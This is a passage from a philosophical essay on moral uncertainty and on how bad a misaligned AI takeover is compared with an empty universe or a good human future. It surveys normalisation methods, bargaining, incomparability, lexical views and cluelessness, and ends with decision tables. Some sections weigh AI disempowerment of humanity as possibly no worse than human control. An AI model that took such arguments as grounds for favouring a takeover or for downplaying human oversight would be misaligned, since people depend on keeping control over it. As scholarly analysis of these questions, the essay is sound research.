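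One remedy is to use the range across every decision a person might face. This also lets some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Telling a small lie, for example, may be trivial for a utilitarian and serious for a follower of Kant.

But a range depends only on its two ends. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory on which nothing can be worse than ten billion lives of agony, and 1% sure of an absolutist theory on which every lie is about as wrong as anything can be. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, the lie is about as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then tell the truth and let her family die, even if she gives the absolutist theory only a 0.000001% chance.

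MacAskill and Moorhouse have a different objection to any rule that fixes the distance between two of the points "worst", "extinction" and "best". Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If the rule still sets that future's value at 1, saving a city must now be worth less than a billionth of what it was worth before. On a view with a low ceiling, the value of saving a city would barely change. Learning the size of the universe would therefore make the unbounded view almost irrelevant to decisions about cities. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this absurd, and I think most people would agree.

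### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the theories' variances instead. Variance measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average, so it depends on all of them, not just the best and worst. Sophie's absolutist theory puts nearly every action at one of two extremes, so it has a large variance for its range. Equalising variances therefore shrinks its values relative to those of the utilitarian theory, which places most actions close together and rates only a few as extremely good or bad.

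Their aim is "equal say", meaning that two theories with the same credence should have the same influence on a person's decisions. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with the value of one option on each axis. The theories without influence form a diagonal line, and the further a point lies from that line, the more influence the theory has. If we use straight-line distance, this distance is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

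Other mathematical definitions of distance lead to different rules, including equal range, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the ordinary definition isn't obviously the right one here. They also support equal variance with an argument based on voting power, measured by how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve decisions by that theory's own standards. A collaborator on the project was less satisfied and wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they had found no clearly best rule.

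The goal of giving theories equal say is questionable. Giving a theory less influence isn't unfair to it, because a theory isn't a person. If more is at stake on one theory than on another, equalising their variances hides the difference. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories compare. It may be only a sensible policy for people who don't want an unlikely theory with enormous stakes to determine their decisions.

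Variance also depends on how likely each outcome is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a "fundamental prior", the probabilities a person would start from before seeing any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change whenever someone learns something new. But people may start from different probabilities, and the choice of prior can reverse the result.

Suppose the only possible futures are the four in the three-theory table. If each has a prior chance of 25%, the upside-focused option is better than the safety-focused one. If the worst future has a prior chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other three are equally likely, the upside-focused option is worse than extinction. This is because a rarer catastrophe adds less to the variance of the ceiling-only view, so we shrink that view's values less and the worst future counts for more. The two options tie when the prior chance of the worst future is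 just under 2%. MacAskill and Moorhouse, using their own assumptions, found the two options about equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

A fundamental prior would also have to cover universes much larger than ours. Nearly all the variance on the unbounded view might come from those universes, where somebody could create far more value than anyone can here. Equalising variances would then give that view very little influence on what we do in this universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a possible reply to their own conclusion that the unbounded view should usually have the most influence on choices between good futures.

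### Judging theories in pairs

We could compare particular theories using what they have in common instead of statistics. On both the unbounded and the ceiling-only views, twice as much suffering is always twice as bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that the two views agree about how bad suffering is. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the ceiling-only view, it should also be worth −10,000 on the unbounded view, which makes the best feasible future worth +10,000 on that view.

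The ceiling-only view and the ceiling-and-floor view have the same ceiling and treat choices between good futures identically, so the best feasible future should have the same value, 1, on both. This puts all three theories on one scale, with by far the most at stake on the unbounded view. On that view, the upside-focused option is worth 6,000 and the safety-focused option about 500. This difference easily outweighs the loss of 1,000 on the ceiling-only view.

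The table below compares the methods, again assuming that "dystopia" means the worst feasible future. In every row, extinction is worth 0 and the combined value of the best feasible future is 1.

| What is equal on every theory | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | −3,334 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.41 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
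| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.41 | 0.55 | −1.5 |
| Variance, with a 25% prior chance of the worst future | 0.39 | 0.51 | −1.9 |
| Variance, with a 1 in 10,000 prior chance | 0.43 | −1.7 | −23.5 |
| Whatever each pair of theories shares | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.0 |

The AI takeover with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst feasible future, and a value of 0 otherwise, is worth about −3.3 in the first row, so it is more than three times as bad as the best feasible future is good. In the last row it is worth −0.002, or almost zero. Maya could make the same predictions and have the same credences in both cases.

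Judging theories in pairs works less well when they have more than one thing in common. Suppose a classical utilitarian theory has an exchange ratio of 1 and a suffering-focused theory has a ratio of 10. An AI's universe with four units of happiness and one of suffering is worth +3 on the classical theory. If both theories give a unit of happiness the same value, the universe is worth 4 − 10 = −6 on the suffering-focused theory, and the average is −1.5. If they instead give a unit of suffering the same value, it is worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 on that theory, and the average is +1.2. Whether the AI's universe is better than an empty one therefore depends on which value we treat as shared, and both choices seem equally natural.

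### Doing without a common scale

Some philosophers think there is no fact about how moral theories compare. John Broome, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, writes that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and that "those units may be incomparable with one another". He concludes that expected value can rarely help with uncertainty about value. If he is right, no row in the table is correct, though a rule such as equal variance could still be a fair way to decide.

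The simplest way to avoid comparisons is to follow the theory you think most likely. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) explains why this method depends too much on how we count theories. Suppose Maya gives 60% credence to the total view and 40% to the minimalist view. She would follow the total view and prefer the AI's universe. But if she noticed that the total view comes in ten slightly different versions, each with 6% credence, the minimalist view would become the theory she thinks most likely, and she would prefer the empty universe.

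She could avoid this by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. All ten versions favour the AI's universe, so it would win with 60%. But this method ignores how much is at stake, so she would make the same choice even if the AI's universe were slightly better than nothing on the total view and unimaginably terrible on the minimalist one.

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to a person's credence in each. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But while negotiating, they believe that an option with 30% of the votes will have a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to the minority.

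Newberry and Ord illustrate the difference with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. The theory she finds most credible favours pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

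A parliament can also go round in circles. Suppose Maya divides her credence equally between three theories, which rank a paperclipper's universe, an empty universe and human extinction, after which aliens may take over. The cycle appears if the rankings, from best to worst, are:

- paperclipper, empty universe, extinction, because paperclips have a little value as ordered objects and most aliens will suffer;
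- empty universe, extinction, paperclipper, because aliens will suffer and the AI's workers will suffer more;
- extinction, paperclipper, empty universe, which is how Anna ranked them.

Two-thirds of the delegates would choose the paperclipper over the empty universe, two-thirds would choose the empty universe over extinction, and two-thirds would choose extinction over the paperclipper, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Newberry and Ord regard this kind of inconsistency as a major theoretical defect. It would disappear if the parliament decided all of a person's choices at once, but nobody could work out what the delegates would decide.

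### Bargaining over the AI's universe

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each theory has one negotiator. For each possible agreement, we calculate how much each negotiator gains compared with a fixed starting point, called the disagreement point. We raise each gain to the power of our credence in that negotiator's theory and multiply the results. We choose the agreement with the largest product.

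Suppose Maya has 60% credence in the total view, on which the AI's universe is better than an empty one by *G*, and 40% in the minimalist view, on which it is worse by *L*. The negotiators can agree on any gamble that leads to the AI's universe with chance *p* and to an empty universe otherwise. If the disagreement point gives each of them their worst option, the total view's negotiator gains *pG* and the minimalist's gains (1 − *p*)*L*. The product is

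(*pG*)<sup>0.6</sup> × ((1 − *p*)*L*)<sup>0.4</sup>.

Changing the units of either theory multiplies this product by the same number for every *p*, so it doesn't affect which *p* is best. The product is largest when *p* is 0.6, so Maya should choose a gamble with a 60% chance of the AI's universe and a 40% chance of an empty one. She doesn't have to compare *G* with *L* to work this out.

That is also the method's weakness, because she would choose the same gamble whether the AI's universe contained a single headache or galaxies full of suffering, as long as it was better than an empty universe on the total view. Many people would also be uncomfortable deciding the fate of the universe by lottery.

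Suppose the AI could be made to run fewer workers and treat them better, and on each theory this compromise lies 70% of the way from the worse universe to the better one. The gamble gives the total view's negotiator 60% of the possible gain and the minimalist's negotiator 40%, so both would prefer the compromise, and the formula selects it.

The answer also depends on the disagreement point, which in ordinary bargaining is what will happen if talks break down. If the disagreement point is an empty universe, the minimalist's negotiator already has the best available outcome and would be worse off with any chance of the AI's universe. The universe therefore stays empty, even if Maya gives the minimalist view only a 1% chance of being right. But negotiations between moral theories are only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen without a deal.

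The result also depends on whether the negotiators consider choices one at a time or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally unsure between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation choice matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she treats the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each, according to the formula. If she combines them, each negotiator can give way on the choice that matters less to it, so she lets the two people die and donates to reducing extinction risk. Bargaining can therefore reflect how much one choice matters compared with another on the same theory, even though it never compares the theories.

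In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one way of averaging the theories. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than averaging on a scale set by statistical rules. Maya can use averaging to put a value on the AI's universe if she can justify the scale. She can use bargaining to choose a gamble, but not to work out how much better or worse that universe would be than an empty one.

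## What if the two outcomes cannot be ranked?

Even someone who is certain of one moral theory may be unable to put a number on the AI's universe. The AI's universe and an empty one may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some suffering may be so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Or we may know so little about what the AI would do that we can justify only a range of expected values.

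### Neither better, worse nor equal

Leah compares an empty universe with one in which a misaligned AI runs a billion workers, whose lives contain close friendships and long periods of pain. After much thought, she judges that neither universe is better. She might naturally conclude that they are equally good and give the AI's universe a value of 0.

Now suppose the AI gives every worker one extra pleasant afternoon. This makes its universe slightly better. If the original was exactly as good as an empty universe, the improved version must be better than an empty one. But Leah doesn't think it is, because an afternoon each seems far too little to settle which universe is better. So the original wasn't exactly as good as an empty universe.

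Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) applies it to a choice between careers in law and philosophy. Suppose neither career is better, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary still doesn't make law better. Then the careers weren't equally good, because any improvement would have broken the tie. Broome's argument about adding Ben to the world has the same form but uses a much larger improvement.

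Perhaps one of Leah's universes is better and she can't tell which. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who has tasted coffee and tea can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. Nobody is such an authority on the value of universes. Chang also describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work closely and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence either way. But a billion lives under an AI that nobody has built are much harder to study than two philosophers' work, so ignorance is a more plausible explanation of Leah's difficulty than of the committee's.

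Chang has another version of the argument that doesn't rely on judgements about particular cases. Suppose enough extra pleasant afternoons would make the AI's universe better than an empty one, and taking enough away would make it worse. If one afternoon can never turn a worse universe into a better one, there must be a universe in between that is neither better nor worse than an empty one. It can't be exactly as good, because then half an afternoon more would make it better and half an afternoon less would make it worse, so a single afternoon would separate a worse universe from a better one. Chang accepts that this resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but she argues that her version doesn't depend on vague words in the way the puzzle does.

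### Parity or vagueness?

Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. We can imagine a long line of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the last in one respect. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the line, Chang thinks such a small difference can't make him incomparable with the next. He must therefore be comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo.

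The same reasoning applies to Leah's universes. If the AI's workers were in constant torment, their universe would clearly be worse than an empty one. We can ease their pain in tiny steps until we reach the universe she started with. If no step makes the comparison impossible, her universe is comparable with an empty one, and the two are on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is a vague word, so each step may seem to leave the universes comparable for the same reason that removing one grain seems to leave a heap.

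Broome thinks vagueness explains all these cases. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he compares a reddish orange with colours that run from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colours in between have no definite answer, because they are redder than the orange on some ways of making "redder" precise and not on others. Similarly, Leah's universe might be worth anything from −0.02 to +0.03, depending on how we make "better" precise. It would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false that her universe is better than an empty one, whereas on Chang's view this would be definitely false.

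Broome once relied on what he called the collapsing principle, according to which, if *X* is definitely not better than *Y*, but it isn't definite that *Y* is not better than *X*, then *Y* is definitely better. This would rule out cases where one thing is definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to another. Carlson (2004) called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, and Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson. Elson likes to holiday in large countries and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France may be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which it could be only if it were definitely large. But the principle also implies that China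 is definitely better than France, which it could be only if France were definitely not large.

Broome's remaining argument is that the comparison seems to change gradually across the unclear zone: the better the AI treats its workers, the better its universe seems to compare with an empty one. Vagueness explains this, because the improved universe counts as better than an empty one on more and more ways of making "better" precise. If every universe in the zone were definitely neither better nor worse than an empty one, it wouldn't be obvious what was changing. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) built a formal model that allows for both vagueness and incomparability, so we can accept that "better" is vague without giving up incomparability. The logician John Nolt rejects both Chang's and Broome's accounts. He thinks parity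 is poorly defined and that people who appeal to vagueness confuse it with incomparability.

Leah may not need to settle this dispute, since none of these views, including parity, gives her universe a single number. If she gave two universes the value 0 because they were on a par, she would be treating them as equal.

### What incomparability leaves standing

Incomparability can affect how much worse one outcome is than another even when it is clear which is worse. Suppose Leah thinks a harsher AI universe, *M*, is definitely worse than an empty one. She then compares the empty universe with a gamble that has a chance *p* of the best feasible future and otherwise leads to *M*. She thinks the gamble is worse than the empty universe if *p* is below 0.1 and better if *p* is above 0.3, but she can't rank the two in between. The formula −*p* / (1 − *p*) then gives *M* a value somewhere between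 −0.11 and −0.43. Leah can say that *M* is less than half as bad as the best future is good, but she can't give a more exact figure, such as a quarter.

Such a range may not exist in some cases. Derek Parfit thought some comparisons were imprecise even for someone who knew all the facts. Chang writes in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that the standard view assumes units of value can measure the differences between any things we can rank on a cardinal scale. Someone who rejects that assumption could hold that *M* is worse than an empty universe but that there is no fact about how much worse.

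Even if some outcomes cannot be ranked, some ratios between outcomes can still be meaningful. Ordinary theories of measurement for quantities that add up, such as length, assume that we can compare every pair of objects and that none is infinitely larger than another. Carlson (2011), in *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability*, drops both assumptions and still proves a result much like the standard one. For example, we might be unable to rank a galaxy of mediocre art against a galaxy of mild pain, but still know that two galaxies of torment are twice as bad as one. It could therefore make sense to say that one AI's universe is twice as bad as another's, even if neither had a precise value in units of the best human future.

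Leah can't conclude that a good human future is better than her original AI universe just because the human future is better than an empty universe and the AI universe isn't. The AI universe might be incomparable with both, so she has to compare it with the human future directly. If the human future contains more friendship, less pain, and at least as much of everything else she values, she can call it better without knowing how to weigh friendship against pain.

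In a talk at Stockholm University, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou suggested that incomparability, if it exists, may be due less to the relation between two options than to one option that can't readily be called positive, negative or fairly neutral. This would make Leah's problem especially hard to avoid, because asking whether a universe is better than an empty one is very close to asking whether it is positive.

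### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. This is a form of lexical priority, named after the way dictionaries order words. The second letter affects the order only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, on this view, we should consider happiness only when two outcomes contain the same amount of extreme suffering.

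The gamble test then has no answer. Suppose *M* contains extreme suffering, and we offer somebody with this view a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and *M* otherwise. They would prefer an empty universe to the gamble for any *p* below 1, even 0.999999. Continuity fails because no such gamble is exactly as good as an empty universe.

Giving *M* a value of minus infinity doesn't solve the problem, because a universe with one victim and a universe with a billion would both be worth minus infinity, as would a one in a trillion chance of either. A better method uses two numbers, one for the expected amount of extreme suffering and one for everything else, and compares outcomes on the second only when they tie on the first. The numbers below are invented.

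| Future | Expected extreme suffering | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 |
| Mindless paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Good human future | 10 | 1 |
| AI with tormented workers | 1,000 | 0 |

On a lexical view, the AI with tormented workers is worse than the human future, and it still makes sense to say that its universe contains 100 times as much extreme suffering. But the human future is worse than mindless paperclips, however much happiness it contains, so only some misaligned AIs are worse than a good human future. There is no ratio between how bad the AI's universe is and how good the best future is, because no amount of happiness equals even one unit of extreme suffering.

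The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two kinds of priority that the philosopher James Griffin distinguished. With "trumping", any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. With "discontinuity", only a large enough amount of the first value is. If avoiding agony trumps bliss, then one second of agony outweighs a billion years of bliss for a whole galaxy, which many people would find hard to believe. Ruth Chang doubts that values often work this way, since even very different things become easy to rank when we compare a feeble example of one with a superb example of the other. A defender could appeal to discontinuity and reply that only prolonged agony has priority.

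The standard objection to both kinds uses a sequence of pains, each slightly milder than the last. In the first case, one person spends a year at a pain level of 100, the worst imaginable. It seems worse for ten people to spend a year at 99, since the pain is almost as bad and ten times as many people feel it. It seems worse still for 100 people to spend a year at 98. After 99 such steps, there are 10<sup>99</sup> people at a pain level of 1, which is a faint headache. If every step makes things worse, and "worse" is transitive, the headaches are together worse than the first person's year of torture.

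Most people with lexical views accept that enough happiness could outweigh any number of faint headaches. But if 10<sup>99</sup> of those headaches are worse than one person's torture, then an amount of happiness that outweighs the headaches should also outweigh the torture.

A defender can reply that one of the steps is false, because at some point pain becomes unbearable and the person would give up anything to make it stop. Perhaps this happens at 80. Then one person's pain at 80 would be worse than the combined pain of any number of people at 79. But the pains at 79 and 80 are nearly the same, so it is strange that a trillion people at 79 should matter less than one at 80. The defender might answer that a small increase in intensity can make a large difference to whether a person can endure the pain, much as one more degree can bring water to the boil.

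The boundary could also be vague. On Broome's approach to vagueness, each way of making "unbearable" precise puts the boundary at a different step. It is definitely true that some step fails, but no particular step definitely fails. This explains why each step looks plausible. But however "unbearable" is made precise, one person's pain still outweighs almost the same pain in a trillion others.

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang discusses a similar sequence in population ethics. She argues that parity lets us keep the plausible thought that a large increase in quantity can compensate for a small loss of quality. Applied to pain, her idea would be that slightly less pain for ten times as many people is sometimes on a par with the previous group's pain rather than worse. If even one step is like this, we can no longer infer that the headaches at the end are worse than the torture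 at the start. Someone could also deny that "worse" is transitive, but that would mean giving up another of the axioms needed to express badness as a number.

These replies make lexical priority defensible, but small probabilities remain a problem. A one in a trillion trillion chance of extreme suffering would matter more than the certain happiness of everyone who ever lives. Since nearly every real option carries some such chance, a person with this view would almost never use the second number. They could ignore very small probabilities, but they would then need to set a cut-off, and a chance just below it would suddenly count for nothing.

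### When the expected value is a range

Someone who can compare every possible outcome may still not know which one an AI would produce. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In a simple case, the unknown effects of an action seem equally likely to go either way. Helping a stranger across the road could change who meets whom and lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could not helping. Greaves thinks we can reasonably treat these possibilities as balancing out. In a complex case, we have specific reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For example, a misaligned AI might trade with distant civilisations that value happiness, or it might threaten them with torture, and nothing about these possibilities suggests that they are equally important.

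One way to represent this kind of ignorance is with imprecise probabilities. Instead of a single probability for each outcome, we use a set of probability distributions, all of which seem reasonable given the evidence. Suppose a misaligned AI's universe can turn out in three ways, and that two of the reasonable distributions are these:

| Outcome | Value | Optimistic distribution | Pessimistic distribution |
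|---|---|---|---|
| Some happy minds | 0.2 | 51% | 10% |
| Lifeless machinery | 0 | About 49% | About 89.5% |
| Extreme torment | −1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.502% |
| Expected value | | +0.1 | −5 |

If every other reasonable distribution falls between these two, the expected value is the range from −5 to +0.1. With a 51% chance of happy minds, the sign changes when the chance of torment is about 1 in 10,000, and we probably can't tell from the evidence whether the true chance is above or below that.

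Taking the midpoint, −2.45, treats both ends of the range as equally credible, which is the kind of precise judgement we couldn't justify in the first place.

When the expected value is a range, one way to choose is the rule of maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. An empty universe is worth 0 on all of them. The AI's universe is worth more than that on the optimistic distribution and less on the pessimistic one, so maximality permits choosing either. It would still permit either if the AI made its universe 0.01 better on every distribution, because the range would then be −4.99 to +0.11. The improved universe would be better than the original, but still not better than an empty one. So ignorance can produce the same pattern in expected values that Leah found in the outcomes themselves.

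Critics object that maximality allows a person to end up with an outcome she considers worse than the one she started with. It permits her to exchange the improved AI universe for an empty one, and then to exchange the empty one for the original AI universe. She could avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second exchange, but some philosophers think her earlier choices shouldn't affect what it is rational for her to do now.

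We can't conclude from a range of −5 to +0.1 that the AI's universe is better or worse than an empty one. We can reject the claim that it is ten times as bad as the best future is good, because that is false on every distribution. To judge whether it is worse than a human future, we need to compare the two on each distribution. Suppose the human future is worth 0.4 on the optimistic distribution and −1 on the pessimistic one, perhaps because artificial minds are more likely to suffer on the pessimistic one whoever is in charge. The two ranges overlap, but the AI's universe is worse on both distributions (0.1 against 0.4, and −5 against −1). If it is also worse on all the others, we can conclude that it is worse than a human future.

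### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that besides not knowing the probabilities, we haven't thought of many of the ways the future could go, and we describe the rest very coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything into paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. In his example, one reasonable distribution gives these versions weights of 80% and 20%, and another reverses the weights. If the paperclips are worth 0 and the humans' share is worth 0.01, the expected value is 0.002 under the first distribution and 0.008 under the second. Each version also contains countless more specific possibilities.

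We could put everything we haven't thought of into a catch-all category, but we would still need to estimate its value. DiGiovanni warns that the possibilities we know about are a biased sample. People may notice the ones that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their projects look worthwhile. We don't know whether correcting for these biases would make the AI's universe look better or worse.

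DiGiovanni illustrates the problem by giving a range of values to each of several futures. A future in which AIs disempower humans and spread into space is worth 0 to 1, which fixes the scale. A future under relatively benevolent humans is worth 0.2 to 2, and one under relatively malevolent humans is worth −0.5 to 0.1. Everything else is worth −0.2 to 1.5. He stresses that he made these numbers up. But if the ranges are reasonable, we can't be sure even that AI takeover is worse than benevolent human control, since the AIs' future could be worth 0.7 and the humans' only 0.2.

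For simplicity, DiGiovanni lets the value of each future vary independently of the others. This may make the futures seem harder to rank than they are, because some unknowns affect human and AI futures in the same way. If it is hard to give any artificial mind a pleasant life, for example, humans and AIs will both find it hard. But he also considers unknowns that affect them differently, such as whether humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy or less cooperative than AIs. Anyone arguing that takeover is worse than human control has to explain why these differences couldn't be large enough to reverse the ranking.

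*A case for ignoring unawareness*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, describes another source of imprecision. The less a mind resembles ours, the harder it is to put its welfare on the same scale as human welfare. Several ways of doing this may seem reasonable, and perhaps none is correct. The minds in a misaligned AI's universe could be less like ours than any animal's, so even a complete description of that universe might leave us with a range of values for their welfare.

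MacAskill reports that the difficulty of making progress has led many people who work on preventing astronomical suffering to conclude that they are "clueless".

### Should we give a best guess anyway?

Many people think we should still settle on a single figure. DiGiovanni (2026) collects and answers their arguments in *Cluelessness*. One argument is that everybody has to choose something, so refusing to compare the options is pointless. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason to think either option is better. If a person has to go left or right at an unmarked fork, picking a road doesn't give her evidence about where it leads.

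Soares and MacAskill have both suggested that possibilities we haven't thought of should cancel out, because we don't know which outcome they favor. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new possibility should change what we expect from the rest. For example, if researchers keep finding new ways for an AI to cause suffering, they have some reason to expect more, so the unknown possibilities were never exactly balanced.

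A more promising argument is that Leah should follow her hunch that the AI's universe would be bad if the hunch is even slightly more reliable than chance and she has nothing better to go on. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has ever checked such hunches against the total value of a universe. Success at forecasting elections or wars is weak evidence that these hunches would be accurate, and their possible biases are evidence that they wouldn't be. He doesn't think we can say which evidence is stronger.

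Critics also point out that we make sensible decisions in ordinary life despite being ignorant of many things. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life we usually understand the important causes and can learn from past successes. That seems right about choosing a doctor, but the two cases differ only in degree, so he has to show that we understand the value of a misaligned AI's universe too poorly for a best guess to be worth anything. His test is whether the comparison changes when we fill in the missing details in different, equally arbitrary ways.

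His argument also depends on his view that a preference is justified only if we have some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would share it. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a competition for critiques of his work, points out that we could meet this standard indirectly, without adding up the consequences ourselves. We often trust a doctor's conclusion without being able to reconstruct the reasoning. But to do the same here, we would need evidence about what our ideal selves would conclude, and it isn't clear where we could get it.

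Even if the defenders of best guesses are right, it is much easier to guess which universe is better than to guess how much better it is. Leah could follow a faint hunch that the AI's universe is worse than an empty one. But to put a number on how much worse, she would also have to name the odds at which she would be indifferent to taking the gamble, and a hunch barely better than chance can't support such a precise judgement.

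### Infinite sums

If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many happy and miserable lives, adding up their welfare may not give an answer. Suppose an AI runs forever and each year creates one life at +1 and then one at −1. The running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we count the same lives in a different order, taking two happy ones for each miserable one, we still count every life, but the total grows without limit. If we take two miserable ones for each happy one, it falls without limit. We can't use these totals to say whether the AI's universe is better or worse than an empty one, or by how much.

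The ranking problem doesn't matter much if the AI affects only a finite region for a finite time. Everything outside that region is the same whether or not the AI exists, so we can add up only what changes. That sum is finite even if the value of the whole universe isn't. If the AI's effects are endless, we can still make some comparisons. When two universes contain the same lives and every life goes better in one of them, we can call that universe better without adding anything up. But an empty universe has no lives to match with the AI's workers, so this method can't show whether their universe is better than an empty one.

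## Which decisions depend on the number?

Suppose a good human future is worth *H*, an empty universe is worth 0, and a misaligned optimiser's universe is worth *m*, which is below 0. Turning a takeover into a good human future gains *H* − *m*, while turning it into an empty universe gains only −*m*. The second gain, as a fraction of the first, is

−*m* / (*H* − *m*).

On the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, we can set *H* at 0.1, the upper end of MacAskill's guess for the value of the human future. People's estimates of *m* vary widely, so the table uses three values.

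| *m* | Gain if a good human future replaces the takeover | Gain if an empty universe replaces it | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 1% |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| −10 | 10.1 | 10 | 99% |

If *m* is −0.001, nearly everything we lose in a takeover is the human future we would otherwise have had, so an empty universe is hardly better than a takeover. If *m* is −10, nearly all of the loss comes from what the AI does, so stopping the AI matters far more than what happens instead.

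### How likely does success have to be?

The same fraction is the chance of success above which building a powerful AI is better than leaving the universe permanently empty. If the AI leads to a good human future with chance *p* and to a takeover otherwise, its expected value is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*m*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than −*m* / (*H* − *m*). A developer would therefore need a chance of success above 1%, 50% or 99%, depending on which *m* is right.

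Developers almost never face this choice. A company that decides not to build an AI leaves billions of people alive, who may build a safer one later or never build one. If that alternative is worth 0.05, the required chances rise to about 50%, 75% and 99.5%.

A more realistic choice is between building the AI now and waiting. Suppose waiting would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%. If waiting added no other risk, it would be better for every *m* in the table. But suppose there is also a 15% chance that a war or pandemic wipes everyone out in the meantime and leaves the universe empty. Then building now is better if *m* is −0.001 (0.080 versus 0.076 for waiting), but waiting is better if *m* is −0.1 (0.068 versus 0.060 for building now). The two options tie when *m* is about −0.03. The decision therefore depends on *m*, as it does whenever we would have to accept some risk of extinction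 to get a better AI.

### Preventing takeovers or making them less bad

Preventing a takeover is worthwhile for all three values of *m*. It would still be worthwhile if *m* were slightly positive, as long as the human future was better. A takeover could also kill everyone alive, which is a good reason to prevent it regardless of what happens in distant galaxies. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell note that the US government values its citizens' lives at about $10 million each when it decides how much to spend on reducing risks. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

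However, *m* affects how preventing takeovers compares with other projects. Suppose that if humanity survives until somebody builds a powerful AI, there is a 20% chance of a takeover and an 80% chance of a good human future.

| Project | *m* = −0.001 | *m* = −0.1 | *m* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the chance of takeover by one percentage point | 0.00101 | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Reduce the chance of earlier extinction by one percentage point | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | −0.019 |
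| Make every takeover 10% less bad | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

If *m* is −0.001, preventing earlier extinction is nearly as valuable as preventing takeover, and making takeovers less bad is worth very little. Making every takeover 10% less bad is worth as much as reducing the chance of takeover by a percentage point if *m* is −0.1, and about twice as much if *m* is −10. One way to make takeovers less bad is to use surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless. Forethought expects society to neglect this kind of work, because hardly anyone cares whether a misaligned AI that kills us goes on to produce a slightly better universe.

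When *m* is −10, the value in the second row becomes negative, because saving humanity from an earlier catastrophe exposes the universe to a 20% chance of an outcome much worse than an empty universe.

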